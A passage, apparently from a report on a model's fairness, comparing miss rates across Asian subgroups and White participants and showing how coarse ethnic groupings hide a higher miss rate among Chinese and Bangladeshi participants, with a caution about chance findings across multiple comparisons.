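| *Asian (second grouping)* | 1,080 | 197 | 18% | 16–21% |

If the researchers used only the second grouping, they would report almost identical miss rates for Asian and White participants, 18.2% and 18.0%. The main grouping shows that the model misses 30% of cases among Chinese participants, 12 percentage points more than among White participants. Indian participants account for more than half of the Asian cases, and their low miss rate offsets the high rate among Chinese participants.

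The model also misses 30% of Bangladeshi cases, but the evidence for a gap is much weaker than for Chinese participants, because the Bangladeshi interval includes the White rate of 18% while the Chinese interval lies entirely above it. The main grouping hides the Bangladeshi result inside a South Asian average of 17%. The Chinese result also needs some caution, because the researchers compared five Asian groups with White participants and could have found one such difference by chance.
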